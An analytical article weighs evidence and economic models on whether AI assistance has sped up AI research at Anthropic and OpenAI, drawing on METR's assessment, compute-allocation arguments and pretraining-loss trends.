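Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR also saw no bottleneck ahead, but that finding covers only the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

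The team's conclusion also rested on evidence other than the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR's reputation gives some reason to trust its judgement. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe it as a nonprofit that is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from the companies it evaluates. But METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

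METR's estimates of algorithmic progress would answer the question most directly, but they were redacted. The public figure covers all progress, including progress from larger training runs, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. With Greenblatt's constants, a doubling of the overall pace would therefore mean that algorithmic progress was about 2.5 times as fast as before.

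### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Algorithms can improve faster for reasons other than AI. A lab might hire better people or discover something that makes many later improvements possible. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it calls this substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted it. METR also reports that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

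If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. With Greenblatt's constants and no additional experiment compute, that speedup would require a researcher uplift of about 4.2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about experiment compute. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, compute for those tests becomes more valuable, and a sensible lab will buy more of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli argues that it did not rule out faster growth in research compute.

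Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose a lab has an amount L of research labour, buys experiment compute C at a price r, and values each unit of progress at v. It wants to make the value of its progress, minus the cost of compute, as large as possible:

$$v\,L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45} - rC$$

The best choice is

$$C = L\left(\frac{0.45\,v}{r}\right)^{1/0.55}$$

So if AI makes researchers K times as productive, and the price and the value of progress don't change, the lab should also use K times as much compute. Algorithmic progress then becomes K times as fast, and Tadepalli uses the exponents to credit 55% of the speedup to AI and 45% to compute. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

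Under this argument, METR's estimate would also imply a smaller uplift for researchers. If experiment compute grew along with uplift, an uplift of 2.2, rather than 4.2, would be enough to make progress 1.8 times as fast. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone would be more than enough.

The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays constant, as Tadepalli concedes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, points out that a lab has to buy extra chips or take them from model training and customers, so each additional chip may cost more than the last. The table shows how much this matters in Greenblatt's formula. The last column assumes, as Tadepalli does, that AI and experiment compute together account for 80% of the acceleration.

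| Each time compute doubles, the price of another unit | Growth in experiment compute at an uplift of 4 | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4 times | 55% | 44% |
| Rises 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| Doubles | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| Rises 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |
| Rises 4 times | 1.3 times | 85% | 68% |

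AI's share of the whole acceleration falls below half only if the price rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That seems unlikely at a company that also needs its chips for a rapidly growing number of customers. Tadepalli responds that researchers and compute may be complements, which would give compute more of the credit. In that case, according to Barlark, AI's share of the joint gain would stay below 75% even if the price rose fourfold with each doubling. Some interviews support this. One Anthropic researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

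A lab might also be slow to reallocate its chips. For AI to account for 80% of the joint gain, Anthropic would need to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs were that careless with compute. Another way to justify METR's figure would be to give labour an exponent of 0.9 instead of 0.55. Tadepalli replies that Epoch AI's estimates show labs spending less on staff than on research compute. Companies tend to spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, so this would be strange if labour mattered nine times as much as compute.

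Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. In Tadepalli's model, the lab expands its compute only because AI has made its researchers more productive. Neither increase would have happened without AI, so METR could reasonably attribute both to AI, though nothing public shows whether it did.

The distinction matters for policy, though, under either definition. Suppose uplift and experiment compute have both grown 2.2 times, so overall progress is 1.8 times as fast. If a law had kept experiment compute at its old level, the same uplift would have made progress only about 1.36 times as fast. Tadepalli therefore concludes that regulators should consider limits on research compute.

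### A bigger model, or a late start?

Claude Mythos Preview was much better than the Opus models that Anthropic released around the same time. If it was also a much larger model, some of the apparent acceleration could be a one-time jump from the increase in size. Larger models take more computing power to train, and writing code faster doesn't make data centres open or chips arrive sooner.

A one-off jump can easily look like a faster trend. Suppose an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 24.5, or 1.63 times as fast. If a larger model adds another 5 points in the first year, the index gains 29.5 points that year, nearly twice the old rate. The next year, without another jump, it gains only 24.5.

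dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with the help of a coding agent and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the figure to 1.69. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a steeper slope. Nor does its statement about training compute fully settle the matter. Training compute could have doubled no faster than before while individual models were above or below the trend.

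dprkay's own view is that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2. With so few models and such wide error bars, several different lines fit.

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed another explanation in a November 2026 comment on the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). In the middle or second half of 2024, the best scores on Epoch AI's public index began to rise about twice as fast. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had started to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025.

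Each company sped up once, at different times, but the frontier did not speed up twice. One might expect it to have done so, reaching about four times its original pace, if AI assistance had caused Anthropic's acceleration on top of the gains from reasoning models. nostalgebraist therefore asks why anyone should look beyond the obvious explanation, that Anthropic adopted the same training method on a large scale about a year after OpenAI.

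The comparison fits poorly with METR's view because OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents heavily. If Anthropic was partly catching up, that could explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 once other developers' models are included. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which would also make the later change look larger.

But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before the break in METR's data, so the explanation holds only if Anthropic didn't expand this kind of training until later. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted the evidence behind that judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether it rebuts nostalgebraist's argument.

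Future models should help distinguish the two explanations. A new training method would raise the pace once, after which the pace would stay roughly constant. If AI assistance is responsible, the pace should keep rising as the assistants improve, unless the remaining bottlenecks become more severe.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Which of these explanations is right also matters for the "dramatically accelerated" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be progressing, or be about to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI rather than from compute or other inputs.

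Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

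The first condition is hard to judge because METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If progress during some long period before AI mattered was 25% faster than METR's average, twice that average would be only 1.6 times the rate the policy refers to. The tentative figure of 80% also puts AI's own contribution slightly below a doubling, although the policy as Cotra describes it requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

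Cotra also calculates how large the researcher uplift would have to be. Better algorithms would have to arrive about 2 to 3 times as fast, and if labour and experiment compute matter equally, uplift must be the square of that, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that uplift might be about 10 by now, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

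In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji reactions on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. On average, they reported being about 12 times as fast, which is similar to Cotra's figure. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, since METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and respondents estimated speed rather than value. Tadepalli's argument would also lower the required uplift considerably, because Cotra's calculation does not allow for experiment compute growing faster than before.

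### OpenAI's pretraining loss

At OpenAI, different measures of progress give conflicting results. The company publishes its own version of the capability index, and in November it also released a record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

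*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026) with Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year, and now rises by about 17%.

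At that rate, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, more than in the previous three years combined. This is surprising because each tenfold increase in training compute normally reduces the loss by less than the one before.

But a sevenfold change in the loss does not mean that algorithms improved seven times as fast, because a lab can also reduce the loss by training a larger model for longer, without any new ideas. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that this explains much of the change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its scaling problems, it could apply the ideas that had accumulated in the meantime and use chips that had been available for some time.

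On this explanation, the old trend was unusually slow and the new one includes a lot of delayed progress. gw isn't certain of this but considers it the leading explanation. It is a strong candidate because the model came out almost exactly when the trend changed. Testing it would require knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train each of the 13 models.

Capability indices don't show a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation for the discrepancy, from a METR note dated 5 December. Models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer, and the loss doesn't measure this. A model could therefore become much better at predicting the next token without a proportional gain on problems that it solves through long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis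 and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a related limitation. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December and noted that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. If faster coding mainly helps researchers build better practice tasks for that stage, the loss won't reflect the improvement, but the index will, as long as the benchmarks aren't saturated.

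Neither measure isolates the effect of faster research. OpenAI's loss record shows a large acceleration, but delayed scaling might explain it. The indices cover both stages of training and show no comparable change in 2026. If coding agents had the same effect everywhere, OpenAI's index should also have begun to rise faster. The effect may take longer to appear at OpenAI, or other causes may explain more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

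### Do the code figures fit METR's estimate?

Anthropic's figure of more than 45 times as much code per engineer allows a rough check on METR's estimate. If a line of code is worth as much as before, the figure implies a researcher uplift of 3.7, 6.7 or 12.2, depending on how easily code can replace other work. The table uses Greenblatt's constants to convert these and some earlier estimates into overall progress multipliers. The last column assumes that experiment compute has grown by the same factor as uplift, as Tadepalli expects when the price of compute stays constant.

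| Basis for the estimate | Researcher uplift | Overall progress, with no extra experiment compute | Overall progress, if experiment compute grows equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's guess, April 2026 | 1.55 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Kwa's central estimate, from 8 times the code | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 45 times the code, elasticity 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 45 times the code, elasticity 1 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
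| 45 times the code, elasticity 2 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 8.5 |

With no extra experiment compute, the increase in code implies that overall progress is 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast, which agrees well with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the agreement is weak support, because ranges that wide would probably have overlapped anyway. It also depends on counting all of Anthropic's code at full value.

If experiment compute did grow along with uplift, the figures fit less well, because the lowest of the three uplifts would put progress at the top of METR's interval and the other two would put it far above. A doubling would require an uplift of about 2.5. With an elasticity of 1, that corresponds to a little over six times as much useful code, so about six sevenths of the 45-fold volume would add nothing. Someone who accepts Tadepalli's argument in full should therefore also believe that most of the new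 code does little for research.

A larger uplift could still be consistent with METR's estimate, for two reasons. Code that engineers wrote between July and September may not have affected a finished model by October. Also, if improvements are getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, the same uplift produces less progress than Greenblatt's formula predicts.

The most useful missing number is how much experiment compute Anthropic uses compared with a year ago. According to Barlark, METR makes only two public statements about research compute: that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. The second may be true simply because Anthropic can keep buying more compute.
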